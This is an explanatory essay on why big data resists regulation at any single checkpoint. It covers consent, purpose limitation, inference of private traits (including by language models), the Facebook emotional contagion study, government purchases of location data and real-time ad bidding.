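# Why big data is hard to regulate at any single point, and how opaque algorithms weaken oversight

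## The argument and its terms

Big data loosely refers to large, varied and often continuously updated data, and to the methods people use to find patterns in them. Shops, phone companies, hospitals and governments gather such data and use them to predict where traffic will jam, how a disease will spread or which borrowers will default. Privacy and discrimination laws limit what these organisations may do. Many of the older rules place a check at a single point, such as requiring a person's consent before a company takes her data or a committee's approval before a study starts. For more than a decade, lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists have argued over whether such checks still work.

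Robindra Prabhu's *Big Data – Big Trouble?* (2015) argues that big data is hard to regulate at any single point and hard to oversee. Prabhu worked at the Norwegian Board of Technology, a public body that advises Norway's parliament and government, and wrote the chapter for Fossheim and Ingierd's *Internet research ethics* (2015), a collection for researchers who work with online data. He observes that the industry is less concentrated than it looks, because many companies less visible than Google, Facebook and Amazon also handle data, often on infrastructure that those larger companies built. Collection, curation and analysis therefore "do not necessarily take place at a single point" where strong rules could apply. Because the algorithms are technically opaque and the analysis runs in real time, the work also "does not easily lend itself to meaningful scrutiny" by traditional means.

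He adds on the same page, 166, that an operation can look harmless and prove intrusive only after someone has performed it. Elsewhere in the chapter he borrows an example from the writer Alistair Croll, in which a company that knows what music people listen to could suggest new songs to them, or could guess their race and refuse them a loan. Such a guess is an inference, meaning a fact or prediction about a person that is derived from data rather than supplied by that person. A reviewer looking at a list of songs has little reason to consider lending decisions.

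In *The Ethics of Big Data*, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2015) reviewed 68 works on the subject and found no commonly accepted definition of big data. The most influential definition, from 2001, is based on volume, velocity (the speed at which data arrive and companies process them) and variety. Some writers instead call data big when they are hard to analyse with current computers, so by their definition the same data stop being big once computers improve.

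Volume probably matters least to Prabhu's argument. Variety matters because a company can combine different kinds of records and learn something that none of them contained alone. Velocity matters because an analysis may be finished before any outsider has looked at it. Anders Sandberg made a similar point in *Asking the right questions*, a 2012 Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post that Prabhu cites. Small businesses and even hobbyists can do big data analysis, despite its name, and they too can ask troubling questions of the data.

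### Four firms and one phone

*Big Data* (2016), a report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, divides the life of big data into four phases: collection, compilation and consolidation, analysis, and use. Here, "the data chain" means these four phases, with the second called "curation", which covers cleaning, merging, labelling and storing data.

Suppose a hospital porter who works nights installs a weather app. The app reads the phone's location every few minutes to show a local forecast, and the company behind it sells the readings to a data broker, a firm that sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship. The broker matches the phone to a name and merges the readings with shopping and vehicle records. An analytics firm buys the merged file and gives the porter a score for risky driving. The score goes up because the phone often moves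 at three in the morning, even though the porter takes the night bus to work and drives only at weekends. An insurer buys the score and raises the porter's premium.

| Step | Firm | What it has | What it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Weather company | Location readings, a record of consent | Any knowledge of the score or the premium |
| Curation | Data broker | The merged file | Contact with the porter, control over what buyers do |
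| Analysis | Analytics firm | The merged file and the scoring formula | Any way to tell a driver from a passenger |
| Use | Insurer | The score and the premium | The readings behind the score |

An inspector would find a consent screen and a list of coordinates at the weather company, and a number and a price at the insurer. The analytics firm makes the mistake about the bus, and the porter pays for it at the insurer. The porter was asked for permission only once, long before either happened.

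*Massive Win for Plaintiffs* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a very similar lawsuit in Illinois. The plaintiffs accuse the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity of paying app developers to build tracking code into apps such as Life360 and Fuel Rewards. The companies allegedly scored people's driving from the movements of their phones and used the scores to adjust premiums. The plaintiffs say the code recorded "driving" even when the phone's owner was riding a bus or a roller coaster. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed the computer hacking claims but let claims under wiretap, credit reporting and consumer protection law go ahead. No court has yet found the allegations to be true.

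The alleged chain is shorter than the porter's because an insurer owns the scoring company, and the plaintiffs found someone to sue. Geography has still caused problems. Texas brought its own case over the same tracking in January 2025. Sixteen months later, appeals judges seemed divided over whether Texas could sue Arity, a Chicago company, in Texas courts at all, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026).

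### What counts as a check

A checkpoint is a fixed step in the data chain where a rule requires permission, review or a test. The weather app's consent screen is one. A rule requiring a state insurance department to approve every score before an insurer uses it to set prices would create another at the end of the chain.

Transparency is the disclosure of information about a system to the people it affects, to a regulator or to the public. An audit is a structured test of a system or organisation against a stated standard, by someone other than its builders. Oversight is broader than both. It is the continuing power of a regulator, court or other outside body to examine what an organisation does and make it change. One can exist without the others. The analytics firm could publish its formula without anyone testing it, or an auditor could find that the formula misjudges bus passengers but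 have no authority to stop the sale of scores.

Prabhu names opacity and real-time analysis as two obstacles to oversight. A system is opaque when the people it affects, or those responsible for overseeing it, cannot learn how it reaches its results. Real-time analysis acts on data as they arrive and may change its own behaviour as it does so. If the analytics firm refits its formula every week, an auditor in March will test a different formula from the one that set the porter's premium in January.

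### The premises

Prabhu's sentences are compressed and leave some steps unsaid. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Data pass through collection, curation, analysis and use, and different organisations often carry out the different steps.
2. Whoever runs a checkpoint can judge only what is visible at that step, and can bind only the organisations present there.
3. Some operations prove harmful only after someone has performed them.

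**Conclusion about checkpoints:** there may be no single checkpoint at which a rule could prevent the harmful uses.

4. Outsiders often cannot learn how the algorithms reach their results.
5. The analysis often runs in real time.
6. Traditional transparency and oversight depend on an examiner who can understand the system, and who has time to do so before it acts or changes.

**Conclusion about oversight:** traditional transparency and oversight do not easily produce meaningful scrutiny of big data analysis.

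Premises 2 and 6 are not in Prabhu's text, but neither conclusion follows without something like them. Premise 2 looks more doubtful. A legislature could make the weather company responsible for what its buyers do, or let a regulator follow the data from firm to firm. A check at collection would then bind companies that had no part in obtaining consent. Whether such rules would work in practice is a factual question, as is whether premise 1 is true. Prabhu offers little evidence for premise 1. He cites Sandberg's post but doesn't say how many firms are involved or how much data they hold.

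The two conclusions are also independent, so a government could solve one problem and still face the whole of the other. If the analytics firm published a formula so simple that the porter could work out the score on paper, the opacity would be gone, but the data would still be spread across four companies. If one company instead bought the other three, there would be an obvious place to inspect, but the inspector might still be unable to make sense of the score.

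Prabhu's phrase "do not necessarily" means that in some cases there is no single point to regulate. "Cannot" would mean that there never is, and one regulator who succeeded at a single point would be enough to refute it. Prabhu's weaker claim is harder to refute, because a critic would have to show that every chain has a point at which a regulator can control it. But not much follows from the weaker claim about any particular chain until somebody has looked at who holds the data.

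"Does not easily" is similarly mild, because it allows for difficult scrutiny, such as an audit that takes two years and a court order. The words "single" and "traditional" narrow his claim further, so it does not cover laws with checks at several steps or new kinds of test.

In an Oxford Uehiro Centre post, Sandberg listed four difficulties in regulating big data: anyone can do the analysis anywhere, they can do it silently, consumers like the services that use their data, and nobody can say in advance which questions will prove harmful. He concluded that public regulation would not be able to enforce formal rules effectively. That comes close to saying that regulation must fail, although he thought mixtures of approaches were worth trying.

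Prabhu uses the post without adopting this conclusion, and his proposals suggest that he doesn't think rules are useless. He wants rules on what people do with data as well as on how they collect and keep it, a shift of emphasis that a Dutch government advisory council also proposed. He expects some help from differential privacy, a technique that adds measured noise to statistical results so that nobody can tell whether a given person was in the data. He also calls for strong legal protections and constant scrutiny of every link in the chain.

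Two years later, Berman and Albright (2017) quoted both sentences in *Children and the Data Cycle*, written for the research office of the UN children's agency UNICEF. They used the passage to support their view that the separation of actors along the chain weakens existing regulation, but did not test the claim. An earlier account had named the people who create data, those who collect them and the experts who analyse them. Berman and Albright pointed out that it omitted the end-users, who decide what happens to a child based on the analysis. In the porter's story, the end-user is the insurer. They proposed measures for each stage, including education for children and parents, independent audits of the organisations that collect children's data, ethics training for analysts, and regular disclosure by the agencies and companies that apply algorithms to children. They therefore read Prabhu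 as a reason for more checks in more places. The legal scholar Susan Freiwald has made a related case against three familiar methods of regulation.

### Two legal models

The law that applies to the porter's data depends heavily on where the porter lives. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute. As the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) explains, Congress has passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of data, and most of them bind the firm that deals directly with the customer or patient. For example, a website for children must get a parent's consent before it collects a child's information, and a hospital generally may not disclose a patient's records without the patient's consent. None of these sector laws would obviously cover a weather app for adults. Data brokers mostly fall outside them too, though the general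 federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices still applies. The analytics firm is in a different position, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act restricts the sale and use of information for decisions about insurance, credit or employment. States have filled some of the gaps, and at least 19 had comprehensive privacy laws by August 2025. In IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026), supporters of the SECURE Data Act, a proposed national law, put the number of states with privacy laws at 22. Experts interviewed for Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (2026) did not expect Congress to pass a federal law that year. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly all processing of personal data in every industry, including collecting, storing, combining, using and erasing it. It exempts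 a few areas, such as purely household activity and national security. If the porter lived in Lyon, all four companies would owe duties under the same law, but a regulator would still have to find out that the broker and the analytics firm existed.

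## Consent, purpose limits and ethics review at the moment of collection

In both American and European law, the oldest check on personal data applies when a company or researcher first collects it. At that point the person is present, the collector is easy to find, and nobody has yet merged or sold the data. But the check can rely only on what people know then.

### What the rules require

The rules grew out of worries about government and bank computers in the 1970s. Katherine Strandburg, a legal scholar, traces their history in a chapter of Lane, Stodden and colleagues' *Privacy, Big Data, and the Public Good* (2014). A 1973 report for the US health department proposed five principles, including that people must be able to stop an organisation from reusing information about them for a new purpose without their consent. In 1980 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, added that collection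 itself should be limited and that collectors should specify their purposes in advance.

American practice then narrowed. Around 2000 the FTC was recommending four principles for websites (notice, choice, access and security), but outside a few sectors such as health care, only notice and consent survived in practice. Strandburg's explanation, which resembles Prabhu's first premise, is that so many different firms held data that substantive rules were hard to write, politically controversial and expensive to police. Regulators hoped that informed customers would discipline the firms instead.

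Under notice and choice, a company posts a privacy policy and treats people as having consented if they keep using the service or fail to opt out. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) contrasts this with the GDPR's express consent, which people must give separately for each kind of processing, through a positive act such as ticking a box. Under the GDPR, a company can sometimes rely on a legal ground other than consent, such as the need to perform a contract.

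European law adds two rules that apply whatever legal ground a company relies on. Purpose limitation means the company may not use data collected for one stated purpose in a way that is incompatible with it. Before putting the data to a new use, the company must normally consider how the two purposes relate, the setting in which it got the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Data minimisation means the company may collect only what it needs for the stated purpose.

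Consent, purpose limitation and data minimisation require different kinds of foresight. For consent to mean much, a hospital porter using a weather app would have to foresee roughly what will happen if he taps "agree", and decide whether a forecast is worth it. Purpose limitation requires the weather company to know its own purpose and somebody to recognise later when a use doesn't fit it. Minimisation requires only that the company know what data a forecast needs.

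### Reading the notices

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), worked out what would happen if Americans took notice and choice literally. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. The median was 2,514 words, or ten minutes at a normal reading speed. From traffic data they estimated that an internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which does not match its own calculation.)

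They also timed 212 people as each looked for answers in one of six policies, and dropped 44 implausible results. Finding one basic fact took about six minutes, which would still add up to 154 hours a year.

The number of sites is the least certain input, because the researchers had to scale up weeks and months of traffic data to a year. The web has also changed a great deal since 2008. But the conclusion would hold despite large errors. If people visited only a quarter as many sites, they would still need about 61 hours, more than a working week.

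On his blog, Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, describes "privacy self-management" as an approach in which the law gives people rights and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each disclosure. He thinks that even people who read everything they were asked to agree to would face too many organisations to manage. They would also be judging each disclosure separately, although the harm may come from many small disclosures that somebody combines years later. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove concludes that the costs and benefits should be assessed cumulatively. He doesn't think the law can simply drop consent, because deciding for people takes away their freedom to choose, and some want to trade their data for discounts.

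Europe's stricter version of consent provides better evidence of agreement because it requires an action, such as ticking a box, and does not treat silence as agreement. But thousands of organisations must now ask for consent, often more than once, and Solove argues that people respond to so many requests by thinking less about each one.

Software might help people read privacy policies. An early standard, P3P, let websites publish their policies in a form that browsers could compare with users' preferences. Popular browsers supported it, though McDonald and Cranor noted that most users were unfamiliar with it. A language model can now summarise an ordinary policy in seconds, so reading time is probably the easiest of these problems to fix.

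A summary of a privacy notice can only cover what the company wrote. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "transparency paradox". A notice simple enough to understand leaves out details that matter, but including them all would confuse even sophisticated users. The details also change as new partners join and existing ones find more uses for the data.

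### Uses nobody has thought of yet

Big data is often valuable for uses that nobody planned, and Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that it is therefore impossible to give proper notice of those uses in advance. Their longer chapter, *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014), illustrates this with smart electricity meters. A utility can explain clearly that it will record a household's consumption in detail, look for patterns and offer advice on saving energy, and a customer can meaningfully consent to that. Later the company may try to work out how many people live in the house, which appliances they own and when they go to bed. It may then add weather records or data from another firm. The company could not have described these discoveries when it first asked for consent.

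Researchers have the same difficulty. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Big Data in research* (2020) doubts that consent counts as informed when the researcher cannot state the purpose in advance or the participant cannot judge the risks. The committees describe three ways to loosen the requirement without abandoning it:

- **Broad consent** covers future projects within defined areas of research.
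- **Tiered consent** lets a participant tick some areas and leave out others, for example allowing cancer research but not genetics.
- **Dynamic consent** keeps participants informed over the years and lets them decide about each new use as it comes up. A large Norwegian study of mothers, fathers and children uses this model.

Dynamic consent answers the objection about unknown uses fairly directly, because participants are asked about each new use when it arises. It demands more effort from participants, who have to keep up with the research for years. It also needs an organisation that stays in touch with them. A health study can manage that, but the data broker in the porter's story has never had any contact with the porter.

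Another reply is that a privacy notice does not have to list everything. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, whose work on medical ethics Barocas and Nissenbaum take up, see consent as a limited waiver. A patient who joins a drug trial waives a few specific protections for a limited time, and does not agree to take other experimental drugs. Doctors' duties and professional standards cover the rest, so the consent form needs to mention only the departures from what patients would normally expect. The same approach would make privacy notices much shorter, but it works in medicine because those duties already exist, and somebody would have to write equivalent ones for weather apps and data brokers.

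Under Solove's "murky consent", doubtful consent would give a company only a weak permission, which a regulator could set aside. The company would also have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. Most of these duties would continue long after collection.

Purpose limitation works better than consent for unknown uses, because nobody has to list them. The weather company only has to state that it collects locations for forecasts. Scoring drivers for an insurer would then be incompatible, even if nobody had thought of it when the porter installed the app. The protection depends on a narrow stated purpose. In research, the Norwegian committees write, "developing artificial intelligence" would probably be too vague, while describing the particular system and its expected operations might be enough. The protection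 also depends on someone noticing the new use, and neither the porter nor the weather company sees how the insurer sets its prices.

### Facts about people who refused

Even if the porter had read the notice, understood it and refused, other people's data could still have revealed information about the porter. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", and their best-known example is the American retailer Target. Some customers had revealed that they were pregnant by signing up for Target's baby shower registry. Analysts compared their purchases with those of other customers to find shopping habits typical of pregnancy, then looked for the same habits among customers who had not disclosed a pregnancy.

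The argument starts with a few people disclosing a sensitive fact. An analyst finds ordinary, visible behaviour that tends to go with it, then applies the pattern to everyone whose ordinary behaviour is on record. Once the people who disclosed the fact are numerous and representative enough, one more refusal makes no difference to what the company can infer. In work on social networks, Mislove and colleagues could infer several attributes across a whole network when as few as 20% of its users revealed them. The company doesn't need names for this, so it is a separate problem from re-identifying people in supposedly anonymous data.

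In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) measured how well Facebook Likes predict private traits. They studied 58,466 American volunteers who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their Likes, about 170 each on average, along with profile information and psychological test results. A Like is a click that shows approval of a page, such as one about a band or a brand, and at the time Likes were public by default. The researchers compressed the table of users and Likes into 100 or fewer underlying patterns. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict each trait and tested each model on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

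| Trait | Score |
| --- | --- |
| African American or white | 95% |
| Male or female | 93% |
| Gay or straight, men | 88% |
| Democrat or Republican | 85% |
| Gay or straight, women | 75% |
| Parents separated before the user was 21 | 60% |

The 88% means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model will give the gay man the higher score 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It does not mean the model labels 88% of men correctly. In the sample, 4.3% of the men counted as gay. Suppose a company chose a cut-off that caught 80% of gay men and wrongly flagged 20% of straight men, which is about what a score of 88% allows. Among 1,000 men with the same proportion, it would flag 34 gay men and 191 straight men, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

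This weakens the claim that the model can determine a man's sexuality, but a hostile employer or relative might still treat the 191 just as badly. The volunteers were also young, 26 on average, and had chosen to use a personality app, so the scores may not apply to everyone.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, and the model relied mostly on popular, less revealing Likes, such as Britney Spears and *Desperate Housewives*. A reviewer checking the list of Likes before collection would probably not have marked either as sensitive. Prabhu's borrowed example of a company that guesses race from musical taste therefore looks realistic, at least in that such a company would do far better than chance.

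Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of volunteers, including thousands who had disclosed the trait in question. A language model can now guess a stranger's age, location or income from their writing without such a survey, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of other people's text how these traits tend to show. In that sense, almost everyone who has written in public now supplies the kind of data those volunteers did, although few of them consented to this use.

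In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) published the first broad study of how well language models can infer personal attributes from text. They gave models comments by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess matched the answers of careful human readers of the same profiles up to 85% of the time, at far lower cost. Neither software that strips identifying details from text nor the models' own safety training offered effective protection.

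By 2026 researchers were testing more demanding forms of inference. *GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a test in which a model must infer a single attribute, such as birthplace or level of education, from a small set of one person's texts. The model must answer "Unknown" unless the texts contain concrete clues, and may not guess from stereotypes. *InferPriv* (2026) examines messages that AI assistants write on behalf of their users. A second model sees only the outgoing message, without the user's stored memories or original request, and gets up to three guesses at something private about the user. Repeating a visible request, such as one for a particular meal, doesn't count, because the model has to identify the private fact behind it. The user may have agreed to everything the assistant does without ever thinking of a lunch order as a disclosure.

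Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count successes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports how often a model's first guess is right and how often the right answer is among its top three. A model that answers "Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain" for someone in Qatar is wrong by the first measure and right by the second. Three guesses still narrow down a person's country considerably, but they reveal almost nothing about an attribute with only three or four possible values. The researchers ran all the models locally, on graphics cards they controlled. Anyone who does this can make inferences without leaving a trace at an AI company, which fits Sandberg's worry that people can analyse data anywhere and silently.

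### The Facebook emotional contagion study

Besides consent, university research on people in the United States normally needs approval from a committee called an institutional review board before it begins. A 2014 study of Facebook users showed how a project could avoid this review without anyone at the university breaking a rule.

Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock, a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory, a former doctoral student there, studied whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's posts. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Software then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. Those who had seen fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand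 words.

Facebook ran the experiment and held all the data. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2014, credits all three authors with designing the research, but only Kramer with carrying it out and analysing the data. Cornell said that Hancock and Guillory had taken part in initial discussions, analysed the results and helped to write the paper, but had never had access to users' data.

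Based on that division, Cornell's review board concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in research on human subjects and that the university did not need to review the study. Facebook had conducted the research independently, and Hancock had seen only results, with no information about identifiable people. The federal rules on such research did not bind Facebook either, since it was a private company running an experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, in which it accepted this account of the rules but noted that the study might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out.

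The researchers in the Facebook experiment treated users' acceptance of the site's data use policy as informed consent. The policy ran to more than 9,000 words and mentioned research in passing. But as Zimmer points out in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, the version in force during the experiment did not mention research. Facebook added the word four months later.

The study is good evidence for the second premise of Prabhu's argument, that a checkpoint binds only the organisations that go through it. Cornell's board could govern Cornell's staff, but the part of the work that affected people took place outside Cornell. If Hancock had altered the feeds himself, the board would have had to review the experiment.

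The gap came from how the rules defined their scope, which a legislature can change. The law professors James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued in 2014 that Maryland had already done this with a statute that applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state. In 2013, the law professor Ryan Calo proposed "consumer subject review boards" inside companies, in a paper that appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Big Data and Privacy Paper Collection* (2021). Under either approach, the experiment would have been reviewed where it took place.

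Review before a study also varies by field. The Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees say that medical and health research in Norway needs advance approval, while research in other disciplines does not. A sociologist who studies millions of social media posts must follow ethical guidelines but does not need a committee's permission. Some researchers who work only with stored data do not think they are studying people. Zimmer favours Carpenter and Dittrich's proposal that boards ask whom a project might harm, including people the researcher never interacts with. A board could then consider the people who refused, though it would still have to predict the harm before the work began.

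### What a check at collection can still do

Privacy notices are useful even if hardly anyone reads them. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that the familiar criticisms of notice-and-consent apply mainly to consent, and that disclosure can serve other ends. For example, disclosure helps with enforcement, because the FTC can treat it as a deceptive practice when a company breaks a promise in its own privacy policy.

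A promise made to customers when their data is collected can sometimes bind a company that never dealt with them, provided the regulator finds out about the breach. McDonald and Cranor describe the case of Cartmanager, which provided shopping cart software to online stores. The stores had promised customers not to sell their data, but Cartmanager, which had made no such promise, secretly rented out the customer lists. The FTC acted against it in 2005 on the ground that it had unfairly violated the stores' policies.

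Minimisation offers a stronger defence, because nobody can misuse data that was never collected. Justin Brookman and G. S. Hans argued along these lines in *Why Collection Matters*, another paper in the Future of Privacy Forum collection. They pointed out that merely holding data exposes people to breaches, misuse by employees, unwanted new uses and government demands. A company's promises about how it will use the data don't remove all of these risks.

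In the porter's case, minimisation would probably have been enough. A forecast needs only a town and perhaps an hourly update, not a precise position every few minutes. With only the town, the analytics firm could not have measured or scored a journey, and the broker would have had little to sell. One rule, applied to one company at collection, would have protected the porter at every later step, so checks at collection don't always fail.

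Data minimisation works for forecasts because they need little data. A family locator such as Life360, one of the apps in the Allstate lawsuit, needs precise and frequent locations to show where people are. Minimisation would still let the app collect those data, so the family would have to rely on purpose limitation to keep the data from an insurer.

Modest cuts may also achieve less than they appear to. Kosinski and colleagues found that even a single random Like improved some predictions, and that each further Like added less than the one before. A company that deleted half of a long list of Likes might therefore lose little predictive power. Minimisation has to be severe to prevent this kind of inference, but severe limits also hinder medical researchers, who often find valuable uses for data that a hospital collected for another reason.

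Purpose limitation could also protect people who never consented, if regulators applied it to finding a pattern in data as well as to using it. Target's customers joined its baby registry so that friends could buy them presents. A rule against using their entries to train a pregnancy model would have left the company without training examples, which would have protected every other customer too. The rule would offer much less protection against a general language model that already contains the pattern.

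The EU's Court of Justice has brought some inferences within the rules on sensitive data. The GDPR bans the processing of data that reveal matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. In case C-184/20, the head of a publicly funded organisation in Lithuania had refused to file a declaration of private interests. The declaration had to name the person's spouse or partner, and an ethics commission would have published parts of it online. Readers could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the partner's name, even though the name is not sensitive by itself. The court ruled in August 2022 that data which can indirectly reveal such a fact count as sensitive, and that the law did not permit publishing the names online.

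The ruling answers part of the objection about inference, because a company in Europe can no longer defend itself by saying that nobody told it the sensitive fact. It also protects the partner, who had no say in the declaration. It is less clear how far the principle extends. A partner's name makes the deduction nearly certain, while a taste for Britney Spears shifts the odds only a little. In October 2024 the court held, in case C-21/23, that online orders for pharmacy medicines count as health data even if it is only probable that the customer intends to take them. If a weak statistical hint were also enough, almost any long record of behaviour would be sensitive, including the porter's locations and most people's shopping. Companies would then need an exception for nearly everything they hold, most naturally the person's explicit consent.

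## When many firms hold and process the data

Susan Freiwald argued in *Managing the Muddled Mass of Big Data* (2013) that merging records from several sources weakens three familiar kinds of privacy rule. She described a database as having length, width and depth. Five years of John Doe's emails make a longer database than six months of them, adding his wife's and children's emails makes it wider, and adding his web browsing and tweets makes it deeper. Big data gets its value from depth, which normally requires data from more than one collector.

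Some rules depend on how a firm got the data. A website for children, for instance, needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data, but Freiwald observed that firms under such rules generally find ways to pass data to others who aren't bound by them. Other rules work only if someone can find whoever holds the data. A parent can tell the website to erase a child's records, and Maryland destroys an arrested person's DNA record if a court later finds them not guilty. If the website has already sold the records, or the state has sent the DNA profile to a central database, the copies will probably survive. Segregation rules keep different kinds of data apart. American law has long treated companies' records differently from the government's, and criminal investigations differently from foreign intelligence.

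Her point about collection applies mainly to the United States because, as she noted, European law also covers later processing. Under either system, the hospital porter can't ask a data broker to erase a file without knowing the broker exists. Partly for this reason, California now runs a public registry of brokers and a platform for deletion requests.

One of Freiwald's examples fits her argument less well because it involved a single government programme and one kind of record. A statute let the government collect records "relevant" to protecting against terrorism, and the government used it to gather records of all telephone calls within the United States and keep them for five years. The relevance requirement failed to limit collection because officials read it very loosely, and Congress voted in 2015 to end the bulk collection.

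### Buying what the police would need a warrant to demand

Government purchases of commercial data are better evidence that segregation has broken down. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act lets phone and email companies voluntarily give customer records to private parties, but generally not to the government. Freiwald pointed out that a private recipient may then sell the records to the government, and that the act sets no limit on buying data in bulk. The government can therefore lawfully buy records from an intermediary that a phone or email company generally could not give it directly.

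The Constitution limits what the police can demand. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a warrant that police in Virginia had served on Google after a man robbed a credit union. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. Google first gave the officers anonymous data on every phone within 150 metres of the building in the half hour before and after the robbery. The officers narrowed the list in stages until Google named three people, including Okello Chatrie. By six votes to three, the court held that the officers had carried out a search under the Fourth Amendment, even though the data covered a short period and a company held them. The amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and the court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid.

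The porter's weather app reads the phone's location about as often as Google did, and the opinion mentions weather apps among those that rely on location. But Chatrie's case was about police demanding location data, and the court did not decide whether they need a warrant to buy it. Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It's Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026) reports that three months before the ruling, the FBI told the Senate it still bought such data. An agency might now need a judge's approval to demand the porter's movements from the weather company, but be able to buy them from the broker without it.

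Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think the court's reasoning should also cover government purchases of location data. If using an ordinary app doesn't mean sharing your location with the world, it makes little sense for a government payment to change that. Laperruque has compared the practice to police paying a landlord a hundred dollars for a spare key instead of going to a judge, a comparison that Resch takes up in *Surveillance for Sale*. The comparison is inexact because a landlord has no right to sell entry to a tenant's home, whereas brokers lawfully sell location data to many kinds of customer. A court might hesitate to forbid the police from buying what an advertiser may buy. The immigration agency ICE has defended its purchases by saying that the data are attached to advertising identifiers rather than phone numbers.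 Laperruque and Ringrose reject this defence because a buyer can often work out whose identifier it is.

They don't expect the courts to settle the matter soon. Agencies buy data in secret, so few people learn that they have anything to challenge, and litigation is slow. The *Chatrie* case is still going on more than seven years after the police obtained their warrant. Passing the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would be faster, but Congress had not done so when they wrote in July 2026. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) described loopholes for warrantless surveillance as still open. Congress can regulate such sales, as it did in 2024 when it barred brokers from passing Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control.

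US intelligence agencies became a little more open in September 2026, when they published their first report on the commercial data they acquire, including statistics on how much of it is sensitive and some spending figures. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, wants Congress to require the same of federal law enforcement. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans. Merging and reading purchased files used to take many analysts, which limited what an agency could do with them.

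The separation between foreign intelligence and ordinary policing is also in dispute. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain from American providers the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), this authority lapsed on 12 June 2026, but agencies can keep collecting until a one-year certification approved by a court in March expires. Congress is debating whether to require a warrant before officials search the collected material for Americans' communications. This requirement would restore some of the separation when officials use the data, which by then are already in one place.

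### Many hands

When many people contribute to a result, it can be impossible to find one person who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computing, where groups and organisations usually build the systems, often with components that others made.

Who caused a harm is a separate question from who has to answer for it. All four firms helped to raise the porter's premium. The analytics firm mistook a bus passenger for a driver, but the mistake would have cost the porter nothing if the weather company had not shared its readings or the insurer had checked the score. There may be no good way to divide the blame among them.

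Who must answer is an easier question, because a legislature can decide it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, treat accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body such as a regulator, which can then impose consequences. That relationship doesn't require a single cause. An employer generally must pay for a crash that its delivery driver causes at work, even if it trained the driver well. A state could likewise make the insurer answer for every wrong score it uses, and leave the insurer to recover the money from the analytics firm.

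Regulation can still work when many firms hold and process the data, but it is harder to choose sensibly which firm should be responsible. An insurer that never sees the location readings can pay for the error about the bus without being able to correct it, though it could still stop buying from a firm whose scores keep costing it money.

### One advertising auction

Four firms is a small number by the standards of online advertising. Suppose the porter lives in Lyon and opens a news site during a break. Many sites fill their advertising space by real-time bidding, which works roughly like this:

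1. A pop-up asks what the porter will allow, and software turns the answers into a short code called a Transparency and Consent String, or TC String.
2. The site's advertising software tells one or more exchanges that it has a space to fill.
3. Each exchange sends a bid request to many potential bidders at once. The request typically describes the page and the device, and may include an IP address, an approximate location and an identifier from a cookie. The TC String travels with it.
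4. Each bidder looks for the identifier in its own records, estimates what it is worth to show this person an advertisement, and makes an offer or stays out.
5. The exchange picks a winner, usually the highest bidder, and the advertisement appears.

The bidding typically takes about a tenth of a second. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which campaigns against the system, estimated from industry figures that the auctions exposed an American's online activity or location 747 times a day on average, and a European's 376 times. The estimate left out Facebook's and Amazon's advertising systems, so the true figures were probably higher.

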